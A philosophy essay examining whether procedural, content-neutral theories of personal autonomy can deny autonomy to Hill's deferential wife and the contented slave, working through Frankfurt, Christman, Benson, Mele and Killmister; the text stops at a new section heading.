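# Can a Content-Neutral Test of Autonomy Rule Out the Contented Slave? Procedural, Substantive and Perfectionist Accounts

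## The deferential wife, the contented slave and the problem they raise

A person has personal autonomy when she governs herself by values and motives that are her own. Liberals appeal to it when they argue that the state may not overrule a competent adult for her own good, and courts appeal to it when they let a patient refuse treatment. Kant used "autonomy" more narrowly, for the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes that moral autonomy from personal autonomy, a capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course in life, often regardless of its moral quality.

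Some people sincerely value their own subordination, and theories of personal autonomy have long had trouble accounting for them. One group of philosophers holds that this value can be as much a person's own as any other, and that only how she came to hold it or how she now regards it could show that it isn't. Their opponents hold that any verdict on whether the value is her own depends, openly or not, on a judgment about subordination itself.

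Autonomy is easily confused with freedom of action and with welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) contrasts freedom of action, the ability to do what one wants without obstruction, with autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the wants themselves. A prisoner can lack freedom of action but keep her own values, while a hypnotised man may walk about freely acting on someone else's. Autonomy also differs from welfare, since people can ruin themselves by choices that are entirely their own, and can be content without governing themselves. *The Happy Slave Isn't Free*, a study of the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, finds a line of commentators, starting with Guo Xiang (died 312), who reject this last point and equate freedom with contentment.

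Moral responsibility is more closely related to autonomy. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that an autonomous agent is always a responsible one, while granting that philosophers can distinguish the two ideas. The converse is doubtful, because a woman who lies to a neighbour on her husband's instructions may well be to blame for the lie whether or not she runs her own life.

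Autonomy can also be local, belonging to a single preference or choice, or global, belonging to a person's life as a whole. The Stanford entry gives the example of an addicted smoker, who is autonomous in general but, on some views, unable to control their smoking.

### Two cases

The best-known case in this debate, the deferential wife, is one of the examples in Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), which first appeared in The Monist's issue on women's liberation. Hill asked whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance, given that servile people seem to sacrifice only their own interests and so to give nobody else grounds for complaint.

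Hill's deferential wife dresses to her husband's taste, entertains the people he wants to see and has sex when he feels like it. She willingly moves to another city when he can get a better job there, and gives her own friendships and preferences about where to live no weight against his job. She loves her husband and is happy, but Hill stipulates that love does not fully explain her deference and that she does not serve him in order to be happy. Nor have they agreed that she will defer on some matters and he on others. She mostly forms no interests, values or ideals of her own, and she ranks those she does form below his. Hill describes her as "quite glad, and proud, to serve her husband as she does."

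That description does not say whether the wife is coerced. In *Ghost-Written Lives* (2023), Garnett stipulates that she is not. Nobody threatens her with violence or with a divorce that would ruin her, and deference is not merely the best of a bad set of options. She regards it as an ideal or a duty and would choose it even if nothing in her circumstances required it. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, since many women, probably most, who commit themselves to unequal relationships do so because social norms have made the alternatives worse. The stipulation separates problems with a person's values from limits on her options. A mugger's victim who hands over her purse has lost some freedom, but nothing is wrong with her values, and the same is true of a woman who grudgingly defers because she needs somewhere to live. If the deferential wife lacks autonomy, the fault must lie in what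 she values or in how she came to value it.

The passage that philosophers usually quote doesn't describe the deferential wife's upbringing or how she would respond to a friend who challenged her. Some tests of autonomy depend on those facts, so any verdict under them applies only to a particular way of completing the story.

The contented slave has an outlook similar to the deferential wife's but lives under a harsher institution. Gerald Dworkin, one of the founders of the current debate, held that the autonomous person "can be a tyrant or a slave". Kristinsson begins *The Limits of Neutrality* with this remark. Dworkin imagined the slave saying, "I define myself as a slave and endorse those attitudes and preferences."

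Suppose a man makes himself another person's slave for life. He knows what this involves, including that he cannot quit. Nobody pressured him, and he had other decent ways to live. Years later he is glad he did it and would do it again. Historical slavery rested on force, which is deliberately excluded here.

In Garnett's version of the deferential wife, the husband may have no legal or social power to make his wife obey, so his authority lasts only as long as she grants it. The slave owner's authority would continue even if the slave stopped accepting it. A critic who denies the slave's autonomy may therefore be objecting to the owner's power, to the slave's values, or to both. A critic who denies the wife's autonomy has much less to object to besides her values and the way she holds them. The slave's case also requires a distinction between local and global autonomy, because his decision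 to enter the position might be his own even if the life that follows is not self-governed.

### Why the wife passes Frankfurt's test

Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential modern test of whether a motive is a person's own. Sider sets out its vocabulary in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever of her desires moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire, and a second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would not move her has a second-order volition against it. Someone who does not care which desires move him has no second-order volitions, and Frankfurt called such a person a wanton.

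On this model, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it at the higher level. This raises the question of what makes the higher-level attitude her own, and adding a third level only postpones the answer. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop without being arbitrary if she commits herself wholeheartedly, that is, without reservation and with no sense that she has reason to keep deliberating.

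Now take the wife's move to the new city.

1. She wants to go because her husband wants to go. This is a first-order desire.
2. She goes, so the desire is her will.
3. She wants to be a woman whom her husband's wishes move, and she is proud of being one. She therefore has a second-order volition in favour of the desire on which she acts.
4. She holds that volition without reservation. Andrea Westlund, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes, finds the character remarkable partly because she "seems so unambivalent about her subservient role".
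5. The test has no further condition. It sets no limit on what the desire is for, so the wife passes.

The standard complaints about Frankfurt's theory do little to change this result. Critics say that "identifying" with a desire might mean only acknowledging it as part of oneself or might mean approving of it, but the wife does both. Nothing in Hill's description makes her deference a compulsion she happens to like, as the addiction of Frankfurt's willing addict is. Scanlon explains that the addict is responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire that moves him is the one he wants. Even if we add that the wife would stop serving if she stopped valuing service, her case is no less troubling. A more damaging complaint is that a hypnotist could implant the whole hierarchy of attitudes, including wholeheartedness. This manipulation problem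 led other philosophers to look at a value's history.

### Kinds of account

On a procedural account, a value is autonomous if the right kind of process formed it or would sustain it. The process is usually some form of critical reflection, and Frankfurt's test counts as procedural in this broad sense. A content-neutral account places no limit on what an autonomous person may value. On a strongly substantive account, some values cannot be held autonomously because of their content, and a preference for slavery is the usual example. A weakly substantive account rules out no preference directly but requires a value-laden attitude or capacity, such as self-respect, which Hill thought the wife lacked. On social-relational accounts, autonomy consists partly in a person's actual social standing and control over her life.

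Knutzen finds the terms "strong" and "weak" misleading and prefers to speak of direct and indirect limits. One theory might count Adam and Eve as autonomous only if they leave the fruit of a certain tree alone, and another only if they can appreciate the reasons that bear on their choices. The first theory counts as strongly substantive because it limits choice directly, but it is not obviously more demanding than the second.

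"Procedural" and "content-neutral" name different properties of a test of autonomy, though many writers use them interchangeably, as does the Internet Encyclopedia's entry. A test is procedural if it examines a process of reflection, and content-neutral if it does not restrict which values can count as autonomous. A test that required only sanity and freedom from coercion would allow almost any value without examining any process of reflection. Another test might count a value as autonomous only if it would survive reflection guided by the truth about people's equal worth. That test examines a process, but nobody could pass it with a conviction of her own inferiority.

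"Content-neutral" is ambiguous, and Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance* (2015), finds three grades of neutrality in the literature. An account may be neutral about which decisions count as autonomous; it may also be neutral about a person's reasons for deciding; or it may be meant to contain no norms at all, even in its description of the competence that autonomy requires. Freyenhagen argues that no account could meet the last standard, and he seems right. Dworkin's test excludes manipulation and requires critical reflection. Judging whether someone was manipulated, or reflected well enough, requires some standard of how people ought to treat one another and how they ought to think. A defender of neutrality can therefore claim only that the standards in the test leave a person's values open.

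### Three claims that cannot all be true

The wife's case makes trouble because each of the following is plausible:

1. The deferential wife is not autonomous.
2. She passes every procedural test of autonomy.
3. Passing such a test is enough for autonomy.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot.

Many readers have the intuition that the deferential wife is not autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who reads Hill's paragraph may imagine a domineering husband, an empty bank account or a girlhood spent learning to obey, and Garnett's stipulations remove the first two. An intuition about Hill's briefly described wife need not carry over to Garnett's version, and philosophers who accept neutrality say that it does not. John Christman, who defends a historical procedural view, grants that autonomous people may want "subservient, demeaning, or even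 evil things" and does not count this as a defect in his theory. Marilyn Friedman, another proceduralist, also allows that a woman can choose subservience autonomously if it reflects her deepest commitments, though she regards such a woman as less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

Garnett makes the case that the wife passes every procedural test, not only Frankfurt's. Her deference may be reflective and responsive to her judgments about what she has reason to do. It may be so basic to her that no argument would change it, but the same is true of anyone's most basic values. She may have learned it through the same education and socialisation that give everyone their values. Garnett argues that human psychology is so plastic that people can hold attitudes of any content in whatever way a theory takes to mark out the true self.

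That argument is powerful against tests that consider only the structure of a person's attitudes or their ordinary history, but less conclusive against a test for something that deference itself might prevent. Deferring is partly a way of reasoning that treats another's wishes as settling what to do, and a procedural test might detect that reasoning without condemning the ends it serves. Several philosophers have tried this approach. In a recent variant, *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh, 2023) tests for competence and for reflection in dialogue across the past, present and future of a choice. Walsh hopes this will expose oppressive upbringing, but still accepts that a person can choose submission autonomously.

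Defenders of substantive and social-relational accounts deny that passing a procedural test is enough for autonomy, so they must explain why their extra condition is part of autonomy. Suppose a theorist says the wife lacks autonomy because her values are false. Garnett asks how false values could be a failure of self-government in someone whose true self, by hypothesis, holds them. Being right about what matters and governing oneself are both good, but a theory that treats them as one good must argue that they are the same. The demand is fair, though social-relational accounts can meet it more easily, since a person whom someone else controls is plainly not in charge of her life.

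The claims might also be true in different senses. The contradiction disappears if the wife lacks global autonomy and the procedural test establishes only the local autonomy of her choice to defer. Garnett's own solution is of this type, holding that a person can autonomously choose a deferential life and thereby choose a less autonomous one. This solution still needs an explanation of why the wife's life is less autonomous, given that she continues to endorse it every day.

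### What neutrality protects, and what it costs

Many readers think that the wife lacks autonomy, but most theorists have adopted accounts on which she can have it, for political as well as philosophical reasons. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live even after long and open discussion. A state that recognised as autonomous only those who live well would have to take sides in that disagreement. It would also gain an excuse to interfere, because autonomy usually protects an adult from others' efforts to improve her life. For example, in *Re T*, a 1992 English case that Freyenhagen discusses, Lord Justice Donaldson held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

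The politics rests on a distinction between self-rule, which is being governed by oneself, and right-rule, which is being governed by correct values. A child who obeys a wise parent has some right-rule and little self-rule. A thoughtful bigot may have much self-rule and little right-rule. Paul Benson and others hold that any theory of autonomy must keep the two separate, as content-neutrality does. But *Autonomy and Orthonomy* opens with a problem for this separation: if autonomy is equally compatible with good and bad conduct, it is puzzling that people regard it as a fundamental human ideal.

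The political argument also needs more premises than its proponents tend to state. Even if a woman's deference is not autonomous, it does not follow that anyone may stop her. Some reasonable people also reject autonomy as a value, so a liberal who justifies the state by appeal to it is already not neutral. Freyenhagen concludes that liberals should ask whether reasonable people could accept the norms in an account of autonomy, rather than whether the account contains norms at all.

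Either verdict on the wife's autonomy creates a problem for feminists. Westlund compares her with the Angel in the House, the self-sacrificing heroine of a Victorian poem, whom Virginia Woolf mocked for taking the leg of the chicken and sitting in the draught. Women are expected to serve others in this way under systems of gender oppression, and some come to want what is expected of them. If the wife is fully autonomous, critics cannot describe what has happened to her as a loss of autonomy and must describe the harm in other terms. But denying her autonomy appears to discredit the considered judgment of many actual women, including those who value care, dependence or religious tradition. Feminists had also objected to older ideals of autonomy because they glorified the self-sufficient, self-made man, whereas a neutral account lets a woman devoted to her family be as autonomous as he is.

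Uma Narayan takes the worry about disrespect furthest. She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and movement and makes them depend on male relatives, but they also value the propriety it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan refuses to treat such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She counts a choice as autonomous if the chooser is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her. Sarah Buss reaches a similar position from the theory of agency. She holds that self-government depends on health, so a person governs herself unless an affliction such as intense pain, fear, depression or obsession distorts her reasoning.

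On this minimal view the deferential wife is autonomous, because she is a healthy adult and nobody forces her. The slave's decision to enter his position also passes, although he would fail Narayan's condition as soon as the owner had to use force to keep him. The view does not depend on any theory of the true self, and it is well suited to settling whose decisions the state must leave alone. It is less useful as an account of how far a person's values are her own. Oppressive norms seldom make people ill and often work without open coercion, so a test for illness and coercion will usually miss them. A woman who weighed a life of service against the alternatives and a woman who grew up without learning that there were any could meet Narayan's conditions equally well.

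## Historical tests: would she reject how she came to value this?

On historical theories of autonomy, a person's autonomy depends partly on her past, so one woman may be autonomous and another not, even if they now hold the same values. These theories are a response to the manipulation problem, which is that a hypnotist could implant everything Frankfurt's test requires.

Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together when she acts. A hypnotist could manipulate her attitudes and still leave them fitting together. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, therefore defines authentic values by their causal history, which must be free of coercion and manipulation.

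Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* retells a much-discussed example from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours and has no interests outside her work. Her colleague Beth values a rounded life and limits her hours. The dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has someone secretly alter her brain until her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and just as enthusiastically. Mele calls the two women psychological twins and argues that a theory concerned only with what is in their heads must count both women as autonomous or neither, although Beth seems to have lost her autonomy and Ann has not. If he is right, autonomy does not depend only on a person's present state of mind. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* attributes this view to several authors, including Mele and John Christman.

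Beth's case is a limited guide to upbringing. The dean overrode her settled values, but a small girl whose parents teach her to defer has few settled values yet to override. Anyone who counts both as threats to autonomy has to explain what they have in common.

### Christman's test, early and late

Christman proposed a historical test in papers of 1990 and 1991, and Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous in having a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Killmister uses the desire for a slice of cheesecake to show how this test differs from Frankfurt's. Frankfurt would ask whether the person wants to want the cake,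 whereas Christman asks how she would feel about the desire if she knew where it came from. If she would disown it on learning that a hypnotist had planted it, the desire is not her own.

In this version she judges the desire as it forms. Mele pointed out that the rationality condition covers only her reflection on that process, and reported that Christman wished to require rationality in the present as well. A boy whose parents force him to practise the piano may also resist every lesson, yet grow into a man who loves music and is grateful to them. This test seems to imply that his love of music is not his own. It gives no clear answer for values acquired in infancy, because nobody can say what a three-year-old would have resisted if she had noticed how adults were shaping her.

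In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) Christman moved the reflection to the present. He also applied the test to a person's basic values and commitments, where the early version had spoken of any desire. Quante (2012) quotes the new conditions in *Autonomous by default*, and Christman repeated them in a 2018 chapter of Foblets, Graziadei and Renteln's *Personal Autonomy in Plural Societies*. A person holds a value autonomously if:

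1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
3. We imagine her reflecting on the value at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate account of how she came to hold it.
4. After that reflection she would not be alienated from the value. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given her sense of who she is over time.
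5. Nothing that distorts reflection constrains the reflection we are imagining.

Christman regards these conditions together as generally sufficient for autonomy. Anyone who meets them holds the value autonomously, whatever the value is.

The reflection is hypothetical, so a person who has never examined her life can pass. She must be able to make sense of her life as the person she is, but Christman does not expect her to decide whether her way of life is the best one available or to imagine herself without it. His wording makes alienation require both a negative judgement and a negative emotion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats either as enough. The difference would matter for a wife who thinks her service is right but sometimes hates it.

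Christman replaced endorsement with non-alienation because he thought endorsement was too weak a condition if it meant merely acknowledging a trait, and too strong if it meant wholehearted approval. An addict can acknowledge his addiction without being autonomous. Almost everyone has mixed feelings about some of what drives her, so a theory that required wholehearted approval would deny the autonomy of ordinary ambivalent adults and invite others to manage their lives. Alienation, which Christman describes as "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", is supposed to mark a threshold between the two. Christman made this change to accommodate ordinary people, but it also counts more subordinate people as autonomous. A deferential wife with private misgivings about moving to the new city would fail Frankfurt's test of wholeheartedness but could still pass Christman's.

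Quante doubts that the change achieves much. A person's attitude to a trait can range from wholehearted approval through mild approval, indifference, suspended judgement and mild rejection to outright repudiation, and Christman gives no criterion for where in this range autonomy stops. Quante also argues that disowning a trait of one's own is an exercise of autonomy, unless the conflict is so disturbing that it leaves the person unable to act. He would presume that adults are autonomous and then consider specific grounds for doubt. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister raises another difficulty for both endorsement and non-alienation, which she calls "authentic alienation", and proposes that two forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy. These disputes concern people who are at odds with themselves. The deferential wife and the contented slave have no such conflict, so they pass Christman's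 test wherever he draws the line.

Moving the reflection to the present may also change the verdict on Beth. She would have resisted the dean's scheme had she known of it, so the early test implies that her new devotion to work is not her own. Under the later test, the new Beth reflects on the episode, and she may well be grateful for it. Christman could reply that she cannot fit the new values into an acceptable story of her life, because nothing she ever thought or did explains them. That reply is plausible for values acquired overnight, but values a person grew up with fit her life story very well.

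### Two upbringings for the deferential wife

We have to give Hill's deferential wife a past before we can apply Christman's test to her. Suppose first that her parents made decisions together and encouraged her to argue with them. She went to university, supported herself for some years and knew couples who lived in different ways. She read feminist criticism of the kind of marriage she later chose but wasn't persuaded. In her thirties she came to believe that a wife should put her husband's wishes before her own.

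She can act on this belief, since she organises the move to the new city and entertains his guests. She can also reflect on it, as she did when she read its critics. She might think about how she came to hold it late at night after the guests have exhausted her, on a visit to the friends she gave up, or during a month when her husband is abroad. Hill's wife is glad and proud to serve, so presumably she would not want to repudiate her deference on any of these occasions. Neither drugs nor terror nor ignorance distorts her thinking, so she meets all five conditions.

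Christman requires only the capacity to reflect critically. A critic might argue that a woman who forms so few values of her own has lost that capacity, but people can have capacities that they seldom use.

Suppose instead that her parents taught her from infancy that a good woman serves her husband. They praised her for giving way and shamed her when she asked for things for herself. Her mother lived like this and seemed content. Her parents also taught her that a girl who wondered whether the arrangement was fair was being selfish, and that adults who taught girls their place were being kind. Nobody beat or threatened her. She had a good education, and as an adult she is a shrewd judge of politicians, novels and other people's marriages.

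This woman is just as good at acting on her deference, and she has a general capacity for critical thought. If she considered a full and accurate account of the praise and the shaming, she would be grateful. The only part of herself she might want to reject is her occasional wish to have her own way. She therefore meets the first four conditions as well as the woman with the open upbringing does, and perhaps more easily, since she has fewer doubts. Only the requirement that nothing distort her reflection could distinguish the two women. She would also pass the early test, because she did not resist as a girl and would not have resisted if she had paid closer attention.

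The contented slave also passes, since his choice was informed and he is glad of it when he looks back. The owner's power over him would count only if it affected how he thinks, for example if fear of punishment had stopped him from noticing his own discontent.

### Benson's objection

The trained wife illustrates an objection that Paul Benson published in 1991. His own example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is much closer to ordinary life. An eighteen-year-old college student does very well in her studies, has many friends and leads an active, challenging life, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. On a plausible reading, she has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's worth depends on her appearance.

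Benson argued that such norms are so deeply ingrained that the student would not have resisted acquiring them even if she had been aware of the process. Christman's test relies on a person's evaluation of her own socialisation, but that socialisation gave her the standards she uses to evaluate it. If it was thorough, she will approve of it, so her approval is poor evidence that she governs herself. Stoljar later used the same objection to argue for a theory that excludes oppressive norms because of their content.

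Benson chose his example well, because the student thinks clearly about most things and her trouble is confined to one part of her life. If he had used a cult member who could not think clearly about anything, Christman could have said that she failed the competence conditions.

Killmister thinks the objection fails. In her example, a woman called Meredith has recently started seeing a much older man, who tells her that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She thinks it over and decides to have surgery. Killmister expects readers to have some doubt about Meredith's autonomy, but none about that of Julie, who hears the same remark and leaves. If Meredith has absorbed patriarchal norms of beauty, Killmister argues, her indoctrination was either partial or total. If it was partial, Meredith has other beliefs and values from which she can criticise the norms, and if she can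 reconcile the norms with all the rest, they have become authentically hers. If it was total, every part of her has been influenced. A critic must then either accept that these values make up who she is or claim that beneath them is a truer self that existed before any social influence. Most of Christman's critics reject the idea of such a self.

The argument works against anyone who thinks that training has hidden Meredith's true self, but Benson can say that, like a small child, she has no truer self and still lacks self-government. Killmister also makes partial indoctrination sound easier to escape than it may be. The trained wife has plenty of other values, including fairness, that she could use to question her deference, but her parents foresaw such doubts and taught her that they are selfish. Killmister claims only that the perspective of a deeply socialised person has authority, and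 agrees that autonomy may require more than Christman's conditions.

### Which influences distort reflection?

The answer now depends on Christman's condition about distortion. According to Killmister, his examples include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education. In the 2009 book he described the relevant factors as those "that we independently know effectively prevent minimal self-understanding". "Independently" means that we must be able to identify the factor without first looking at the value it produced. His examples meet that standard. A man in a rage cannot think clearly about chess, his debts or his marriage, and anyone can establish this without asking what he concludes. But neither the student nor the trained wife is affected by any comparable factor.

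Christman also mentions manipulation, though Killmister complains that he does not explain what it is. Parents teach honesty to small children through praise, shame, stories and example, and the wife's parents taught deference in the same way. If her lessons were manipulation and lessons in honesty are not, the difference cannot lie in the method. Hiding other ways of life from her would be a difference in method, but this wife knows about other kinds of marriage and disapproves of them. Christman concedes part of the point in his chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). He discusses Sarah Buss's criticism that citing brainwashing and manipulation does not explain why they undermine a person's agency, and he calls her criticisms well taken.

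A defender of neutrality could compare how the wife thinks about deference with how she thinks about everything else. If she is shrewd about her neighbours' marriages but panics, goes blank or changes the subject whenever someone questions her own, something is inhibiting her reflection on this one value. The comparison does not assume that deference is bad. It would equally detect inhibition in a man whose father taught him to despise all dependence and who panics at the thought of accepting help. It might also detect inhibition in many women with the second upbringing.

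But it would also rule out people whose autonomy hardly anyone doubts. Christman's example is a happy and devoted parent for whom it makes no sense to ask whether she really should love her children. If her inability to take the question seriously is healthy and the wife's is not, the obvious explanation is that children deserve that kind of devotion and husbands do not, which is a judgement about the values themselves.

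Quante points out that neutrality is even harder to maintain because the reflection is hypothetical. To imagine what someone would conclude, we must use either her actual psychology or general assumptions about what people need and how they reason. If we use the trained wife's psychology, we will predict gratitude. If we use general assumptions, we may well predict that she would repudiate her upbringing, but the test then no longer depends on her own perspective, as it was meant to. A reviewer of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects to letting onlookers judge on a person's behalf, which he finds close to perfectionism, and would require some actual reflection. That requirement would exclude a wife who had never thought about her life, but not one who regularly reflects on it and is grateful to her parents.

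A theorist can therefore list distorting factors without deciding which upbringings are bad, so long as the list contains only things that visibly damage or block reflection. But a test based on this neutral list will count as autonomous some women whose training was thorough and who can discuss it calmly. Anyone who insists that these women all lack autonomy needs a further objection to the training, and it is hard to state one without mentioning what the training taught.

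### Christman's replies

Christman's most recent reply questions how many such women exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025), he calls procedural conditions "rather stringent" and says it is unclear whether the victims of oppression whom critics have in mind would meet them. His entry in the same encyclopedia similarly holds that a plausible theory must count most adults as autonomous, but makes an exception for people living under "oppressive and constricting conditions". This is persuasive as a claim about real lives, because training in subservience often comes with fear, isolation or poor schooling, any of which could make a person fail these conditions. But it does not answer Benson, because Benson's student is well educated, sociable and successful.

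The 2014 chapter, "Coping or Oppression", revises the theory. Christman describes four women, all based on real stories. Abby, a keen runner, is paralysed from the waist down in a car accident at twenty-five. After a period of despair she takes up writing again and becomes an accomplished poet and short-story writer. Bernice has a similar accident but never adjusts; she drinks, isolates herself and resents the loss of her old life. Kaew leaves Thailand at twenty-two for what she believes is a factory job in Japan. The job turns out to be in a brothel, where she has to work off a huge debt under threat of violence. She pays it off after four years but stays, sends money to her family and eventually helps to manage the bar and traffic other women. Traffickers force Irina into the same work. She never stops hating it, and she hides money and plans to escape, though she has not yet found a way.

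Abby and Kaew both accept their new lives, but Abby seems to recover her self-government in doing so, while Kaew seems to lose hers. Irina and Bernice both resist, which seems to preserve some of Irina's autonomy and diminish Bernice's. Christman argues that the injustice of the circumstances cannot fully explain these differences, because Kaew and Irina suffered the same injustice, and Abby and Bernice the same misfortune.

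His explanation uses practical identity, the basic set of commitments that guides a person's choices, such as those of being a mother, a teacher or a Muslim. When someone acts as a teacher, her identity gives value to what she does, and doing it confirms for her that being a teacher is worthwhile. Christman calls this reflexive self-affirmation. She can do it without stopping to reflect and without celebrating her life as a whole. She becomes alienated when the process breaks down, for example because she feels ashamed of acting as she does. Bernice uses her wheelchair but cannot affirm herself as a person who uses one. Irina rejects the identity of prostitute even while she works as one, and affirms herself as a survivor.

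Christman tries to repair a weakness in the 2009 test with this account. He admits that he had left self-acceptance underdeveloped and open to the regress that troubled Frankfurt. Affirmation that occurs in acting does not need approval from a higher level of the self. He also calls the new condition weakly substantive, but only in the sense that a person must find her identity worth having, whether or not it is, because she could not otherwise act from it.

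Christman's intuitions about the cases are open to challenge. Bernice may simply be unhappy. It is reasonable to hate what an accident did to one's life, and on Quante's view making that judgement is itself an exercise of autonomy. Her drinking and the painkillers could explain why something seems wrong with her, and they would count against her under the competence conditions anyway. Christman himself says he is not confident that she lacks autonomy and claims only that she is less self-governing than Abby.

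Kaew's case matters more here, because she has come to accept a life that others forced on her. Christman's verdict depends on how she sees herself. If she sees herself as a resilient survivor who is providing for her family, and she meets the other conditions, we should not deny that she is autonomous. If she could accept such a life only by thinking of herself as worthless, she is not autonomous. Degrading work can settle the question only through its effect on her sense of her own worth. He adds that she may not know which description fits, and that friends, therapists or aid workers might help her find out, so how others treat her could partly determine whether she is autonomous.

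The deferential wife seems to count as autonomous under this revised test. Each time she gives way to her husband she acts as a devoted wife, and she is proud of being one. She does count her own friendships and preferences as insignificant, which might suggest an identity built on self-denial. But her pride is a sense of worth, even if it depends on serving someone else, and she could have it after either upbringing. Benson's student is harder for Christman to count as autonomous. She regularly feels bad about herself, so the process of affirmation may have broken down, and the revised test might reveal a problem that the earlier one missed. A classmate who had absorbed the same norms but happened to be beautiful might still pass, because she might enjoy affirming herself when she looked in the mirror.

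Christman accepts such results because, as he argues in his work on embedded identities, an autonomous person need not be able to step back from her social roles or change them. His chapter in Foblets and colleagues' volume cites Saba Mahmood's work on women who embrace traditional Islam and seem to outsiders to lack agency, but who have a powerful and fulfilling sense of identity. He also discusses the Crow of the American plains, whose way of life ended when the United States confined them to a reservation. Their leader Plenty Coups said of the years after the buffalo went away that "after this nothing happened." In Christman's interpretation, the Crow were alienated because they had lost the practices that gave their actions meaning, and more choices would not have restored those practices. He holds that people who feel alienated from a group must be able to leave it, but that a state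 need not encourage everyone to consider leaving.

Christman treats autonomy here as a political status that entitles a person to an equal part in collective decisions. If the trained wife lacked it, her fellow citizens would have grounds to discount her voice. Christman writes, as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, that liberation from oppression must leave room even for "those who endorse traditional and authoritarian value systems". This argument is a good reason to let her speak and vote, but a weaker reason to think that her values are her own.

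Christman thus has a consistent answer to Benson, but it means accepting some of the cases that Benson meant as counterexamples. A slave who never stops wanting freedom and a slave who is sincerely glad to serve can also both meet his conditions. In the 2014 chapter, Christman recalls Charity Bowery, a slave in North Carolina who set her heart on buying freedom for some of her children, but her owner sold them away one after another. He believes that people like her kept a minimal autonomy because slavery did not destroy their sense of who they were.

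### Mele's alternative: bypassing and unsheddable values

Mele's own theory does not depend on what a person would think of her history. According to Killmister, it rules out values that are "compelled" in a technical sense, which Mele marks with an asterisk. A person's value is compelled in this sense if it meets four conditions. First, outside influences gave it to her by bypassing her capacities for self-control, so she did not acquire it through her own critical reflection and judgement. Second, she could not get rid of it, or even weaken it, unless her circumstances changed radically. Third, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, unlike Odysseus, who arranged for his crew to keep him aboard when the ship passed the sirens. Fourth, she has never had other values that would support the new one, apart from any that were themselves compelled.

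Beth is the clearest case. The dean's procedure bypassed her judgement, she did not ask for it, she cannot shed the values it gave her, and her earlier love of a rounded life did not support them. If she now feels grateful, that makes no difference, because the same procedure produced the gratitude. The main advantage of Mele's theory over Christman's is that a person's approval of the training that shaped her no longer settles whether the training was acceptable.

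The theory also distinguishes between the two deferential wives. The woman with the open upbringing formed her view of marriage by thinking about it, so nothing bypassed her capacities. The trained wife learned hers in infancy, and Mele treats capacities that have not yet developed as bypassed. This would also matter for any being created with its values already in place. Mele's example is a child whose parents describe the hellish fate of doubters so vividly that she can never question her religion. The wife who learned that doubt is selfish is in a similar position. Her attachment to deference is compelled if she cannot loosen it and no value she acquired independently supports it, but not if new friends or a few years of reading could weaken it. Mele can therefore deny that some trained wives are autonomous without assuming that deference is bad.

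The contented slave passes the test easily because he used his judgement when he made himself a slave. He might pass even if he had asked his owner to condition him to be glad of his slavery, because he would have arranged for his own judgement to be bypassed.

Mele and Christman agree that an autonomous person can have values she cannot shed, but they disagree about values formed in childhood. Mele requires that she reached her unsheddable values through her own judgement. Christman accepts them whatever their origin, as long as she would not be alienated from them, and he writes in the 2018 chapter that values can be "unsheddable or non-negotiable" and still deserve respect as autonomous.

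Killmister considers the problem of childhood decisive against Mele. Many people cannot give up their love for their parents, their trust in scientific and mathematical proof or their concern for other people's needs, and much of this probably comes from early socialisation. The harder case for Mele is self-control, which he thinks requires a person to believe and desire on the basis of evidence. Someone has to teach children to care about evidence before they can reason about whether they should. Mele could answer that people endorse this attitude when they grow up, so that other values come to support it. Killmister replies that they could not assess it without relying on attitudes towards evidence that they acquired in the same way. Under Mele's test, the attitudes that self-control depends on would then be compelled.

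A defender might exempt whatever helps build the capacity for self-control, arguing that it cannot bypass a capacity it is creating. Lessons in weighing evidence enable a child to ask the questions that the stories about hell stop her from asking, and one can recognise that difference without judging what she ends up believing. The exemption seems fair, but it does not cover love for parents or moral convictions. A girl whose family taught her from infancy that she is anybody's equal may be as unable to shed that belief as the trained wife is to shed hers. Julie, who left the man who wanted her to have larger breasts, may have been such a girl, and Killmister worries that Mele's theory could wrongly deny that Julie acted autonomously. To count Julie as autonomous and the trained wife as not, Mele would need to treat a lesson in equality differently from a lesson in deference, but none of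 his conditions depends on what a lesson teaches.

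## Reflective skill, answerability and deference: excluding servility by its form

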